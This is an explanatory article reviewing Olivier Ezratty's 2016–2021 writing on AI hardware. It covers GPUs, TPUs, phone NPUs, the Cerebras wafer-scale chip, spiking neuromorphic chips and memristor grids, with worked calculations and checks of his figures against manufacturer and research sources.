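# Olivier Ezratty's analyses of AI hardware, compute and neuromorphic chips

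## Ezratty's writing on AI hardware and the chip concepts it relies on

Olivier Ezratty is a French engineer, consultant and author who explains computing technology in long free ebooks and on his blog, *Opinions Libres*. Between 2016 and 2021 he wrote a great deal about artificial intelligence, mainly for companies. Some of that writing covers the processors that train and run neural networks, the memory that supplies their data, and the electricity this hardware uses. Ezratty trained as a software engineer and does not design chips. He bases his judgments about hardware on what manufacturers, researchers and analysts publish, so the reliability of each judgment depends largely on the type of source he used.

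Ezratty began his career in software, according to his *English bio and background* (Ezratty, 2006), last updated in October 2026. After the engineering school Centrale Paris, he joined Sogitec, a subsidiary of the Dassault group, in 1985 and worked on electronic publishing. In 1990 he moved to Microsoft France, where he launched the first version of the programming tool Visual Basic and later ran the marketing department, then the division for outside developers. He has worked for himself since 2005. In his *Bio en français*, he calls himself a *veilleur technologique*, roughly a professional technology watcher.

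Ezratty saves news items through the year and goes through them when it is time to write, a method he calls "squirrel and hazelnuts" in *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle 2018* (Ezratty, 2018). He also draws on startup databases, research preprints, university courses, analysts' reports and videos. He collected more than 1,500 documents for the 2018 edition and admits that his coverage has gaps. The method is good for breadth and for dates, but weaker at settling whether a manufacturer's figure is right, because ten documents may all repeat the same measurement.

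Ezratty expects to be wrong in places. In *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle*, Ezratty (2017) says that the new edition let him correct many technical errors and errors of judgment in the previous year's text. In later editions, he asks readers for corrections and adds them to the file without announcing a new version.

### From the 2016 series to the 2021 ebook

Ezratty's AI texts begin with *Les avancées de l’intelligence artificielle* (2016), a series of nine blog articles published from March to May, which he wrote while still discovering the subject. In the second article, he describes memristors, components whose resistance depends on past current, which lets them store the strength of a connection between neurons. He also describes TrueNorth, an IBM chip that simulates a million artificial neurons, and suspects that Nvidia's graphics processors are less well suited to the job.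 In the eighth, Ezratty (2016) asks how long Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) can continue, and lists specialised processors among the ways forward if it falters. In *Les avancées de l’intelligence artificielle… en ebook*, Ezratty (2016) released the whole series on 17 May as a free 158-page volume.

*Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle* followed in October 2017. It had 362 pages and was downloaded more than 32,000 times. One of its eight parts covers infrastructure, and Ezratty lists the questions it addresses: why AI now uses graphics processors and "neuromorphic" ones, how the two differ, and why training a network is so different from running it. The November 2018 edition grew to 522 pages. Its hardware part adds a classification of the chips, the possible effect of quantum computing, and how to design a system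 within energy, security and telecommunications constraints.

*Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle 2019* (Ezratty, 2019) announced a 624-page edition with an important update on AI processors and 2,380 links to sources, up from 1,563 the year before. Ezratty gives the increase as 768, but it is 817. Small arithmetic errors like this recur in these texts, so the sums are worth checking. *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle 2021* (Ezratty, 2021) describes the last edition, published on 23 February 2021. Its 742 pages cover fifteen months of news and include a large update on AI processors, with companies including Nvidia, Intel, the British startup Graphcore and the reconfigurable-chip maker Xilinx, and a new part on the energy footprint of AI.

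Between editions, he analysed individual chips on his blog. In August 2019, he examined the wafer-sized processor of the American startup Cerebras in *Le plus grand processeur d’IA* (Ezratty, 2019). Two weeks later, he looked into a startup that promised to solve very hard problems quickly in *Le mystère MemComputing* (Ezratty, 2019), and conceded that he was not able to check its science himself. In *Le nouveau GPU A100 de Nvidia* (Ezratty, 2020), he reviewed a new data-centre chip and asked readers for a transistor count he had failed to find.

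By then his attention was moving to quantum computing. He published his first ebook on the subject in September 2018, and he has published no AI edition since 2021. In 2022 he co-founded the Quantum Energy Initiative, which works on the energy use of quantum computers, and the 2026 edition of his *Understanding Quantum Technologies* runs to 1,822 pages. Nearly all the recent interviews and talks that Ezratty lists in *Revue de presse et événements* concern quantum technology, although in February 2025 he commented on the power that new AI data centres in France would need.

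### What a neural-network chip computes

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a function to the sum. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers it learns. Training adjusts these parameters using data, such as millions of images. Inference is running the trained network on a new input.

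According to Ezratty, training a network takes several orders of magnitude more computation than using it to recognise one object, because training has to adjust all the parameters and bigger networks come with bigger training sets. A phone can therefore run a network that it could never have trained. Inference can still require a lot of computation in total because, as he noted in 2019, a server may have to perform it for a very large number of users at once.

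In the Cerebras article Ezratty sets out the calculations that an AI chip has to perform. Most of the work is multiplying matrices and vectors. Take a layer of two neurons that receive the same three inputs: 2, 1 and 3. The first neuron has the weights 0.5, −1 and 0, and the second has 1, 2 and −1. Written one above the other, the two rows of weights form a matrix, and multiplying it by the inputs means working along each row:

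0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 1 + 0 × 3 = 0

1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = 1

This takes six multiplications and four additions. The two rows can be computed independently, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on thousands of rows at once. One of the six multiplications is by zero and doesn't affect the result. Ezratty points out that the matrices in neural networks sometimes contain many zeros, which designers can exploit to save work.

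The network then applies a non-linear function to each sum. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, since multiplying by one matrix and then by another gives the same result as multiplying once by their product. Ezratty's example is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sums 0 and 1 above become 0.5 and about 0.73. In 2020 Ezratty asked, as a layman's question, how a chip made for multiplying and adding can calculate an exponential. He found that software can break such functions down into long series of multiplications and additions, or look up the values in a table. The first five terms of the series for e^−1, 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24, add up to 0.375, compared with a true value of about 0.368.

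Training requires derivatives as well. Suppose that the second neuron should have produced 1 instead of 0.73. The derivative of the error with respect to a weight gives the direction in which to move that weight, and how strongly. If half the squared difference serves as the error, the derivative for the second neuron's first weight is

(0.73 − 1) × 0.73 × (1 − 0.73) × 2 ≈ −0.106

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves the weight a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes from 1 to about 1.001.

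The small size of that change explains the choice of number format. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and a movable point, so it can easily represent 1.001. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. If these are spread evenly from −4 to just under 4, they are 1/32 apart, so 1.001 rounds to 1 and the correction is lost. After training, the weights no longer change, so rounding does much less harm. In units of 1/32, the second neuron's weights become 32, 64 and −32, the weighted sum is 32, and dividing by 32 gives 1 as before. Integer arithmetic also uses less energy. These differences explain why, in Ezratty's description, servers train models in floating point and phones run them in integers.

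In 2019, Ezratty overstated the need for high precision in training. By 2020, he was writing that people who train neural networks avoid high precision where they can, and that combining 16-bit multiplication with 32-bit addition was popular because it used the hardware so efficiently.

In the worked example, the chip uses each weight for only one multiplication, so it fetches as often as it multiplies. Fetching from ordinary memory is slow. According to lecture slides by Petrot (2024), the typical size of DRAM, the main working memory of most computers, grew 500,000-fold between 1980 and 2023, while its access time fell only from 375 to 30 nanoseconds. A processor running at 1.4 gigahertz goes through about 42 clock cycles in 30 nanoseconds. Moving the data also takes energy. CMRR (2019), a memory research centre at the University of California San Diego, attributes both the delay and the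 energy use to the conventional design that keeps memory and processor apart.

Designers can reduce this problem by putting memory inside the processor chip, usually SRAM, which is fast but takes up a lot of room, or by stacking memory chips right beside it, an arrangement known as HBM (high-bandwidth memory). Processing many inputs at once also helps, because each weight then has to be fetched only once for all of them. Ezratty called faster access to memory indispensable in 2016, and in 2019 he described chip makers as competing to move it closer to the computing units. The 2019 article says that this memory holds the network's "hyperparameters", but he means the parameters. Hyperparameters are normally settings that people choose before training, such as the step size of 0.01 above.

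### Types of processor, and how to compare them

The CPU (central processing unit) is a computer's general-purpose processor, with relatively few powerful cores that can each follow different instructions. The GPU (graphics processing unit) began as a chip for drawing images. Its thousands of small arithmetic units carry out the same operation on many numbers at once, which is what matrix multiplication requires. Google designed its TPU (tensor processing unit) for neural networks from the start; "tensor" is the general word for arrays of numbers such as vectors and matrices. An NPU (neural processing unit) is a small block that handles inference inside a larger chip, typically in a phone. Ezratty writes that phone NPUs in 2019 had at most a few dozen small matrix multipliers.

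Two further terms, ASIC and FPGA, describe how a manufacturer builds a chip, so they can overlap with the other names. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has circuits fixed for one purpose; a TPU is an example. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) has circuits that its owner can reconfigure after manufacture. According to Ezratty, an ASIC performs better and costs less per unit but is expensive to develop, while an FPGA costs little to start with. As an invented example, if an ASIC costs €10 million to design and €10 per unit to make, and an FPGA that does the same job costs €110 per unit, the ASIC is cheaper beyond 100,000 units. Ezratty also applies the term ASIC to ordinary Intel and Nvidia processors, whose circuits are fixed but not for one purpose.

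For chips in phones and connected objects, he tracks TOPS per watt, or trillions of integer operations per second for each watt of power. In 2019 he put the figure between 1 and 3. A watt is a joule per second, so 1 TOPS per watt is a trillion operations per joule. At 2 TOPS per watt, the ten operations in the worked example would take 5 trillionths of a joule.

Performance per watt is easy to misuse. Huawei's Ascend 910, a server chip in the same article, reaches 512 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers and 256 trillion on floating-point numbers, with a maximum power of 310 watts. This works out to 1.65 trillion operations per second per watt for integers and 0.83 trillion for floating-point numbers. The article also gives the startup Groq's chip 8 trillion floating-point operations per second per watt, far outside Ezratty's range, though he says only that the chip is "supposed"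 to deliver its performance. Chips can reach peak figures like these only if their arithmetic units never wait for memory.

### Two senses of "neuromorphic"

Strictly, a "neuromorphic" chip has circuits that imitate neurons and synapses, the connections between neurons. Éduscol, the French education ministry's website for teachers, defines it in roughly this way, as an electronic circuit inspired by how information circulates in a network of neurons. In 2019, Ezratty gave a similar description of what he called the "purest" form of neuromorphic chip, in which each neuron has its own inputs, outputs, computing functions and memory and connects to others in a mesh. Some chips also use spiking neurons, which receive and send trains of pulses instead of continuous numbers. Ezratty names IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi as examples, and warns that spiking neurons are hard to program.

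Elsewhere he uses "neuromorphic" for almost any chip that runs neural networks. Ezratty (2018), in *Les batailles industrielles de l’intelligence artificielle*, an article for Forbes France, writes of the "neuromorphic" units in Nvidia's GPUs and in new phone chips from Huawei and MediaTek. He then explains that these units are mainly simple multipliers for small matrices, three by three or four by four, which is the arithmetic of the two rows above. In the seventh article of the 2016 series, Ezratty (2016) had compared AI with aviation because an aircraft takes the idea of wings from birds but has no feathers and does not flap. A matrix multiplier is based on the nerve cell in a similarly loose way.

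Ezratty's use of "neuromorphic" shifts from text to text. In 2016 he distinguished GPUs, which simulate neural networks, from "real" artificial neurons and synapses like those of TrueNorth. In the Forbes article he called Intel's Nervana processors neuromorphic and its Loihi merely "specialised". In the strict sense this is backwards, because Loihi has spiking neurons, while Nervana's chips multiply matrices. He wrote of the "purest" form in August 2019, but thirteen days later, in the piece on MemComputing, he returned to the broad usage and applied the word to deep-learning components that keep their memory near the circuits that do the arithmetic.

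The distinction matters when a statement is true in only one sense of "neuromorphic". Ezratty writes in 2018 that neuromorphic processors are made with the same manufacturing techniques as traditional ones. That is true of matrix multipliers, and more or less of TrueNorth, which Samsung made with CMOS, the standard silicon chip technology, but not of memristors, which by Ezratty's own 2016 account add a good dozen steps to production and had given manufacturers trouble with high reject rates. A reader who misses the difference may also assume that a phone's NPU uses as little power as TrueNorth, or take Nvidia's sales as evidence that imitating the brain is profitable.

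## GPUs, TPUs and wafer-sized chips, judged from manufacturers' documents

For the processors he examined most closely, Ezratty relied mainly on manufacturers' launch announcements, white papers and technical articles. A manufacturer knows exactly how many transistors and arithmetic units its chip has, and the theoretical peak speed follows from the number of units and the clock rate. It also chooses which programs to time and which rival chip to compare. At launch, it may not disclose the price, and it has few customers to cite. Readers can therefore check each number in Ezratty's account of a design, but his guesses about real speed, cost and adoption could not be checked until other evidence was available.

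### The Kirin 970 and Google's TPU

In September 2017 Huawei announced the Kirin 970, a phone chip with an NPU that it had developed with the Chinese startup Cambricon. Ezratty had little information about the chip when he wrote *Et l’IA entra dans les smartphones !* (2017) for *Opinions Libres*. Huawei said it could perform 1.92 trillion floating-point operations per second and recognise 2,000 images per minute, compared with about 60 for its earlier chips. Ezratty converted the 2,000 to 33 images per second. Video runs at about 30, so he concluded that the phone could follow an object in a video in real time. His conclusion holds for whatever network Huawei tested, but a larger one would run more slowly.

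The NPU contains multipliers for 3×3 matrices. Ezratty recognised this as the size of a typical filter in a convolutional network, the kind usually used for images. The network slides a small grid of weights across the picture, and at each position the chip multiplies nine values by nine weights and adds the products. He saw nothing intelligent in this operation, since "L'IA est dans le logiciel" (the AI is in the software). He saw the practical benefits as low power consumption and speech recognition without sending data to a server. He noted that Huawei had not made clear whether the NPU could train networks or only run them, and he expected other phone-chip makers to copy the idea. By the time of his 2019 article, Qualcomm, Samsung and Apple had NPUs.

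Two of Ezratty's technical remarks are wrong. He says Apple's rival unit performs 900 million operations per second, about half of the Kirin's 1.92 trillion. That is less than a two-thousandth of the Kirin's figure, so he presumably meant 900 billion. He also writes that sending errors back through a network during training is fairly easy because the weight matrices can be inverted. The two-by-three matrix in the earlier example has no inverse, and training doesn't need one, because it multiplies the errors by the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

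Ezratty compares the Kirin with Google's TPU. The first TPU generation has one multiplier for 256×256 matrices, and the 2017 generation has two for 128×128 matrices. These multipliers work on weights and inputs of any kind, and they are large so that the chip can use each number it fetches in many multiplications. Ezratty, however, describes their sizes in pixels and notes that 256×256 is a common resolution for image recognition. In 2020 he himself explained that software has to convert calculations on images 224 or 227 pixels wide to fit the sizes a chip supports.

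Matrix size is also a poor guide to speed. The 256×256 unit can perform 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle, and the two 128×128 units can perform 32,768 in total. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, can perform 40,960, although each of its 640 tensor cores handles only 4×4 matrices. Ezratty also compares 92 trillion floating-point operations per second for Google's chip with 120 trillion for Nvidia's, but the 92 trillion are operations on 8-bit integers, not floating-point ones.

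### From the V100 to the A100

In August 2019 Ezratty predicted that the V100's successor would have about twice as many transistors because of a finer manufacturing process. The successor, the A100, had more than two and a half times as many on a chip of almost the same area. Ezratty gives its launch date as 14 June 2020 in one place and 14 May in another; the May date is correct, since he published the article on 19 May.

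Most of Ezratty's figures match those in Nvidia's V100 white paper, *The World's Most Advanced Data Center GPU*, and in its description of the A100 (NVIDIA, 2020).

| | V100, Ezratty | V100, Nvidia | A100, Ezratty | A100, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 21 | 21.1 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Tensor cores, full design | 732 | 672 | 512 | 512 |
| Tensor cores, chip as sold | 640 | 640 | 432 | 432 |
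| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 1,555 | 1,555 |
| Maximum power (W) | 300 | 300 | 400 | 400 |

The only serious discrepancy is the 732. Ezratty was also puzzled that Nvidia described a fuller version of each chip that it did not seem to sell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* offers an explanation. The A100 design has 128 multiprocessors, which are clusters of arithmetic units with their own fast memory, and Nvidia switches on 108. Few chips this large are made without a defect, so the spare clusters let Nvidia sell many it would otherwise have to scrap.

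A tensor core multiplies two small matrices and adds a third. Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4×4 matrices requires four multiplications, so a V100 tensor core performs 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle. An A100 tensor core performs 256. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately gives the peak speeds:

V100: 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion cycles per second ≈ 125 trillion operations per second

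A100: 432 × 256 × 2 × 1.41 billion cycles per second ≈ 312 trillion operations per second

Both results match Nvidia's published peaks for 16-bit multiplication. Ezratty was right that having fewer tensor cores was not a step backwards, but his explanation is slightly wrong. He says the new cores seem to handle 8×8 matrices, which are "four times" larger. Multiplying two 8×8 matrices takes 512 multiplications, eight times as many as for two 4×4 matrices, so an A100 tensor core needs two cycles to do it.

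The A100 also introduced a number format called TF32. It has the eight exponent bits of an ordinary 32-bit number, so it covers the same range, but only ten bits for the digits after the point, as in the 16-bit format. Just above 1, its values are 1/1,024 apart. The weight of 1.001 from the training example would be rounded to about 1.00098, which keeps most of the correction, but a correction a tenth that size would be lost. The chip therefore stores weights as full 32-bit numbers and uses TF32 only for the multiplications inside the tensor cores.

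Ezratty describes the format correctly. The A100's tensor cores shorten 32-bit inputs to TF32 before multiplying them, but he writes that the chip can multiply matrices in 32-bit floating point, and he expected the extra precision to be useful mainly in science. He doesn't mention that the new tensor cores can calculate with 64-bit numbers, which helps scientists more. They do this at 19.5 trillion operations per second, compared with the V100's 7.8 trillion.

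Nvidia claims a further doubling for sparse matrices, those with many zeros. Ezratty notes that they are especially common in language networks, but he doesn't mention that the A100 gains speed only if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Suppose four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −1.1. The developer replaces −0.1 and 0.2, the two closest to zero, with zeros and retrains the other two. The chip then stores only those two weights and their positions, picks out the matching inputs and does half the multiplications. According to Nvidia, dozens of networks lost virtually no accuracy this way. That result concerns inference; how to speed up training with the same method was still a research question.

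Memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.7, less than the 2.5 for arithmetic speed. In the worst case, the chip uses each 16-bit weight only once, so it must fetch two bytes for every multiplication and addition. The memory bandwidth of 1,555 gigabytes per second then allows about 1.6 trillion operations per second, or half a percent of the peak. Ezratty pointed to the larger on-chip cache, 40 megabytes instead of 6, as a way to refill the matrix units faster.

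The A100 server chip was much more efficient than the V100. Its peak of 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second (TOPS) at 400 watts is about 1.6 TOPS per watt, compared with 0.2 for the V100. That is within the range of 1 to 3 TOPS per watt that Ezratty had given for phone chips less than a year earlier.

Ezratty then estimated the number of transistors in one arithmetic unit, which Nvidia does not publish. He divided 54.4 billion transistors by 128 multiprocessors and got 425 million for each. If arithmetic takes up 45% of them, that leaves about 191 million for 160 units, or 1.2 million per unit. The division is correct, but the 45% is an assumption, and the 160 units do not include the tensor cores. Each multiprocessor has four tensor cores, which together can do 1,024 multiplications per cycle. Counting each of these multiplications as one more unit lowers the average to about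 160,000 transistors. That figure is too crude to be right, because a 16-bit multiplier is smaller than a 64-bit one, but it shows that his estimate could be several times too high. He saw support for his estimate in an Intel paper that put floating-point calculation in a conventional processor core at a million transistors. A conventional core is built differently, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

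Ezratty repeats Nvidia's results for the A100, which was three times as fast as the V100 at training BERT, a Google language model, seven times as fast at inference, and about 1.5 to 2 times as fast in scientific computing. *Inside the NVIDIA Ampere Architecture* (Krashinsky and Giroux, 2020) gives the test conditions. The training test compared eight A100s with eight V100s, both using 16-bit arithmetic. For inference, the A100 used 8-bit integers and sparse weights and was split into seven independent parts, while the V100 used 16-bit numbers. Part of the sevenfold gain therefore comes from the A100's simpler arithmetic. Nine scientific programs ran 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast, close to the gain in memory bandwidth. Ezratty concluded that everyone would end up running their own benchmarks on their own applications, which was sound advice given that the A100's gains ranged from 1.5 to 7 times.

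### The Cerebras wafer

Cerebras instead sought more computing power by making a single chip out of nearly a whole silicon wafer. Ezratty gives three reasons why chipmakers don't normally do this. First, they print circuits by projecting light through a patterned plate, the reticle, and the equipment can expose only a limited area at a time. He admits that he doesn't know exactly where that limit comes from. Second, larger chips have more defects. As an invented example, suppose that defects fall at random, averaging one per 1,000 square millimetres. The share of chips without any is then e^−0.815, or 44%, for the V100's 815 square millimetres, and e^−46, practically zero, for the wafer's 46,225. Third, the chip has to get rid of its heat.

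The Cerebras chip consists of 84 dies in a 7 by 12 grid, each about 550 square millimetres, which is smaller than a V100. The manufacturer, TSMC, normally cuts a wafer apart along narrow strips between the dies, but here it leaves the wafer whole and lays short wires across the strips. *Wafer-Scale Deep Learning*, a set of Cerebras conference slides, shows how the company handles defects. The wafer has spare cores and links, which replace the faulty cores and reconnect the grid around them. Because the chip has 400,000 small cores, losing a few has little effect. A custom connector absorbs the difference in expansion between the silicon and the circuit board, and water carries the heat away through a cold plate.

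Ezratty writes that each "core" consumes about 175 watts, for a total of 15 kilowatts, but he must mean each die. At 175 watts each, the wafer's 84 dies would use 14,700 watts, while its 400,000 cores would use 70 megawatts. Each core actually gets less than 0.04 watts. The wafer uses about 0.32 watts per square millimetre, slightly less than a V100's 0.37. The difficulty is supplying so much current to a single object and removing so much heat from it.

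The 15-kilowatt figure appears in neither the slides nor the press release, though other accounts from the time give similar values. Baas also gives 15 kilowatts in *The World's Largest Chip*, a set of university lecture slides. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by computer architects, gave a range of 15 to 50 kilowatts just after the announcement, and *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (2020) gives 20 kilowatts for the complete system, the CS-1.

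His comparison with Nvidia is harder to justify. Ezratty estimates that it would take about 80 V100s to match one wafer, though he adds that the two are not necessarily equivalent. Cerebras (2019) puts the wafer's area at 56.7 times the V100's, and its 1.2 trillion transistors are 57 times as many. The ratio of operations per cycle is lower still. The CS-1 has about 380,000 working cores, each capable of eight 16-bit operations per cycle, or 3 million in total. The V100's tensor cores perform 81,920, so at equal clock rates the wafer would match 37 V100s. It could do better on data with many zeros, because its cores can skip any zero and don't need Nvidia's two-in-four pattern.

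The advantage was smaller in an actual test. *TensorFlow as a DSL for stencil-based computation* (2022) describes running the same diffusion problem on a CS-1 and on four V100s. The CS-1 was about two and a half times as fast as the four V100s together, which would make it equivalent to about ten. The test probably understates what the wafer can do, because it ran a physics calculation written in a tool meant for neural networks. But Cerebras had promised "hundreds or thousands of times the performance of existing solutions", depending on the workload.

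Cerebras claims 3,000 times as much on-chip memory as the leading GPU, but this compares its chip's 18 gigabytes with only the V100's 6-megabyte cache. Nvidia's specifications list another 30 megabytes of registers and local memory on the chip, and including them reduces the ratio to about 500. Ezratty instead compared the 18 gigabytes with the 32 beside the V100's processor. He concluded that memory access would be much faster on the Cerebras chip but that networks could not have many more parameters. He was right about the limit. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) gives a training requirement of 8 to 16 gigabytes per billion parameters, so a network with one or two billion would fill the 18 gigabytes. Cerebras later added external memory from which the weights stream onto the wafer.

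Ezratty ended by asking how the wafer connects to the outside world, what it would cost, whether the usual AI software would run on it, and whether it would make new applications possible. He guessed that a server would be at least 5 rack units high (a rack unit is about 4.4 centimetres). Cutress (2020) reported in *342 Transistors for Every Person In the World* that the CS-1 took up 15 units and cost a few million dollars. By Ezratty's reckoning, 80 V100s need five servers of 10 units each, so the wafer saved space, but far less than he had hoped. Cerebras promised that developers could keep their usual tools while its own program assigned the layers of a network to areas of the wafer. Ezratty also expected supercomputing centres to be interested in such designs, and the two studies of physics calculations support this.

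### The 2019 startups, Nvidia and Google by 2026

The same article surveys other companies that were designing AI chips for servers, relying throughout on manufacturers' figures, some of which should have aroused suspicion. Groq, founded by former members of Google's TPU team, promised 400 trillion operations per second at 8 trillion per watt, which implies that the chip would use only 50 watts. Habana Labs, from Israel, claimed that its inference chip processed 15,000 images per second at 100 watts. A V100 processed 3,211 at 320 watts, so Habana was claiming 15 times as many images per joule. Wave Computing put 16 processors of 16,000 cores each into a server, for a total of 256,000 cores, which Ezratty gives as 128,000. He did spot a weakness in Wave's design, which used ordinary DRAM while Nvidia used the much faster HBM.

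Wave Computing filed for bankruptcy in April 2020. Intel bought Habana in late 2019. In his A100 article, Ezratty writes that Intel was gradually dropping the chips of Nervana, which it had bought in 2016, in favour of Habana's. He thought Intel was struggling to settle on an AI strategy. The Japanese group SoftBank bought the British company Graphcore, which had raised $310 million by the time of the survey, in 2024. Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia in December 2025, and its founder joined Nvidia.

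Cerebras remained independent and grew. Ezratty put its funding at $112 million in 2019, while Baas gives about $200 million for the same month. In May 2026 the company raised more than $5.5 billion by going public at $185 a share (EconoTimes, *Cerebras’ May IPO Raised More Than $5.5 Billion at $185 a Share*, 2026). It has contracts worth $25 to $26 billion. On 11 November the shares closed about 45% below the issue price (EconoTimes, *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price*, 2026). They then jumped 17% on higher revenue and a deal with Microsoft (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026). They rose again in early December on a partnership with Nvidia, but remained below the issue price (finanzen.net, *Cerebras-Aktie*, 2026).

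Cerebras's wafer-sized chips are used for fast inference, but they are expensive. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, reports that a Cerebras system ran the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120B at 2,988 tokens (word fragments) per second for a single user. Kundu and colleagues compare a rack of two CS-3s, the 2024 model, with a rack of 24 Nvidia B200s that draws about as much power. The Cerebras rack's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 2.3 times as high, but it costs an estimated $5 million, more than three times as much as Nvidia's. Nvidia's rack therefore delivers about 1.4 times as much 16-bit computing per dollar, and nearly three times as much 8-bit computing.

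In 2018 Ezratty attributed Nvidia's dominance as much to CUDA, the programming platform that AI software libraries support, as to its processors. Nvidia still dominates, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites estimates that GPUs bring in about 80% of AI chip revenue and that Nvidia will hold 70 to 75% of the market through the decade. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors, almost four times as many as the A100. Memory bandwidth increased more, to five times the A100's. Patel and Singh consider memory the decisive limit now, because a language model has to read its weights again for every token it generates. In November 2025 Google released Ironwood, the seventh generation of its TPU. Patel and Singh conclude that specialised chips of this kind are the better choice for large, stable workloads, while GPUs remain the flexible default and do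 most of the training.

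## Neuromorphic chips and memcomputing, judged from research papers

The server chips of Nvidia, Google and Cerebras all multiply ordinary numbers and differ mainly in how they bring the weights to the multipliers. Ezratty also followed two lines of research that change the calculation itself. Spiking neurons mostly add instead of multiplying, and memristors multiply in the same component that stores the weight. For these he relied more on research papers, and reports about those papers, than on product launches. A paper can establish what a laboratory built and measured, but a small working device does not prove that a large one will work. Whether small-scale results would hold at larger scale became the central problem when he looked into the startup MemComputing.

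### Spiking neurons and TrueNorth

A spiking neuron keeps a running total called its potential. Each incoming pulse adds the weight of its connection, and the potential leaks away over time. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and its potential resets to zero. For example, a neuron might have a threshold of 1, a potential that halves at every step, and two inputs, A with a weight of 0.6 and B with a weight of 0.3.

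| Step | Incoming pulses | Potential | Outgoing pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 | no |
| 2 | none | 0.3 | no |
| 3 | A and B | 0.15 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.05 | yes, then back to 0 |
| 4 | B | 0.3 | no |

The neuron never multiplies by a weight, and it does almost nothing at step 2. The energy saving should come from running circuits only when a pulse arrives and from keeping each neuron's weights close by.

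Ezratty did not explain his 2019 remark that spiking neurons are hard to program, but the example shows one reason. Raising A's weight from 0.6 to 0.601 leaves the outgoing pulses unchanged. Lowering it to 0.55 means the potential at step 3 reaches only 0.9875, so the pulse disappears. Because the output either stays the same or jumps, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent cannot use it to adjust the weight. Researchers work around this by replacing the threshold with a smooth curve during training, or by training an ordinary network and converting it to a spiking one.

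Ezratty described IBM's TrueNorth more fully than any other spiking chip, in the second article of his 2016 series. It has 4,096 cores, one million neurons, 256 million synapses and 5.4 billion transistors, and uses 70 milliwatts. By his figures, an Intel Core i7 of the time used 15 to 130 watts with fewer transistors, and an Nvidia card for cars used more than 200 watts and needed water cooling. He expected that chips like TrueNorth could be stacked because they produce so little heat.

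A chip's power draw doesn't measure how much work it does. Ezratty also reports that TrueNorth performs 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, which is about 22 trillionths of a joule per operation. Nvidia's A100 uses about 0.6 trillionths of a joule for an 8-bit operation at its peak. The operations aren't equivalent, the A100 is six years newer, and it often runs below its peak. Still, on these figures TrueNorth saves energy only if the spiking network needs less than about a thirtieth as many operations. That might be true for a sensor that mostly records nothing new, but it seems much less likely for a language model, which multiplies by billions of weights for every token.

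Ezratty reported that IBM aimed to build a computer with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would use one kilowatt. Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would provide the neurons using 700 watts, but only 2.6 trillion of the synapses. Intel came closer to the neuron target with Hala Point, a research system it announced in April 2024. Hala Point combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, the successors of the Loihi that Ezratty mentions, and has 1.15 billion neurons, about a ninth of IBM's target. It uses up to 2,600 watts, more than two and a half times the power IBM aimed for.

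In 2016 Ezratty thought neural hardware would take a while to leave the laboratory but probably had a bright future. He was right within about three years if "neuromorphic" is used broadly enough to include the NPUs in phones, but Hala Point, which is neuromorphic in the strict sense, is still a research machine.

### How closely to copy the brain

TrueNorth has 256 synapses per neuron, whereas neurons in the human cortex have 5,000 to 15,000 each, according to the seventh article in Ezratty's series. The brain also has several hundred types of neuron, and other cells vary the insulation around nerve fibres, which changes the speed and strength of the signals. Researchers were still arguing over whether memories reside in the neurons or the synapses, and Ezratty thought neurons probably store intermediate levels rather than ones and zeros. Copying all this would require measuring it at a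 scale of nanometres, but scanners resolved about a millimetre.

Ezratty's figure of 10 trillion synapses for an adult brain is far too low. The 30 billion neurons he counts in the cortex would have at least 150 trillion synapses at 5,000 each, and elsewhere in the same article he puts the total at 100 to 1,000 trillion.

Ezratty concluded that copying a brain was both a distant prospect and unnecessary. He argued that a programmer can simulate the brain's higher functions without reproducing its cells, just as people do chemistry without mastering the Higgs boson. He did not apply this argument to hardware, where it weakens the case for chips like TrueNorth, because if the low-level detail is unnecessary, a matrix multiplier may resemble a nerve cell closely enough.

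### Memristor grids

Since a memristor stores a weight as a resistance, Ohm's law can do the multiplication: the current through the component equals the voltage times the conductance, the inverse of the resistance. Engineers place memristors at the crossings of a grid and apply each input as a voltage to one row. The currents that flow into a column add up by themselves. Conductance can't be negative, so each neuron gets one column for its positive weights and another for its negative ones. For the second neuron of the earlier example, with inputs of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 1, 2 and −1, the currents are:

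positive column: 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4

negative column: 0 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3

The difference is 1, as in the digital calculation. The grid performs all its multiplications at once, and the weights never move. But the answer is only as accurate as the resistances, and the chip uses energy to convert numbers into voltages, and currents back into numbers.

Besides the manufacturing trouble, Ezratty noted in 2016 that titanium oxide memristors seemed to survive only a limited number of writes. This limit matters much more for training than for inference.

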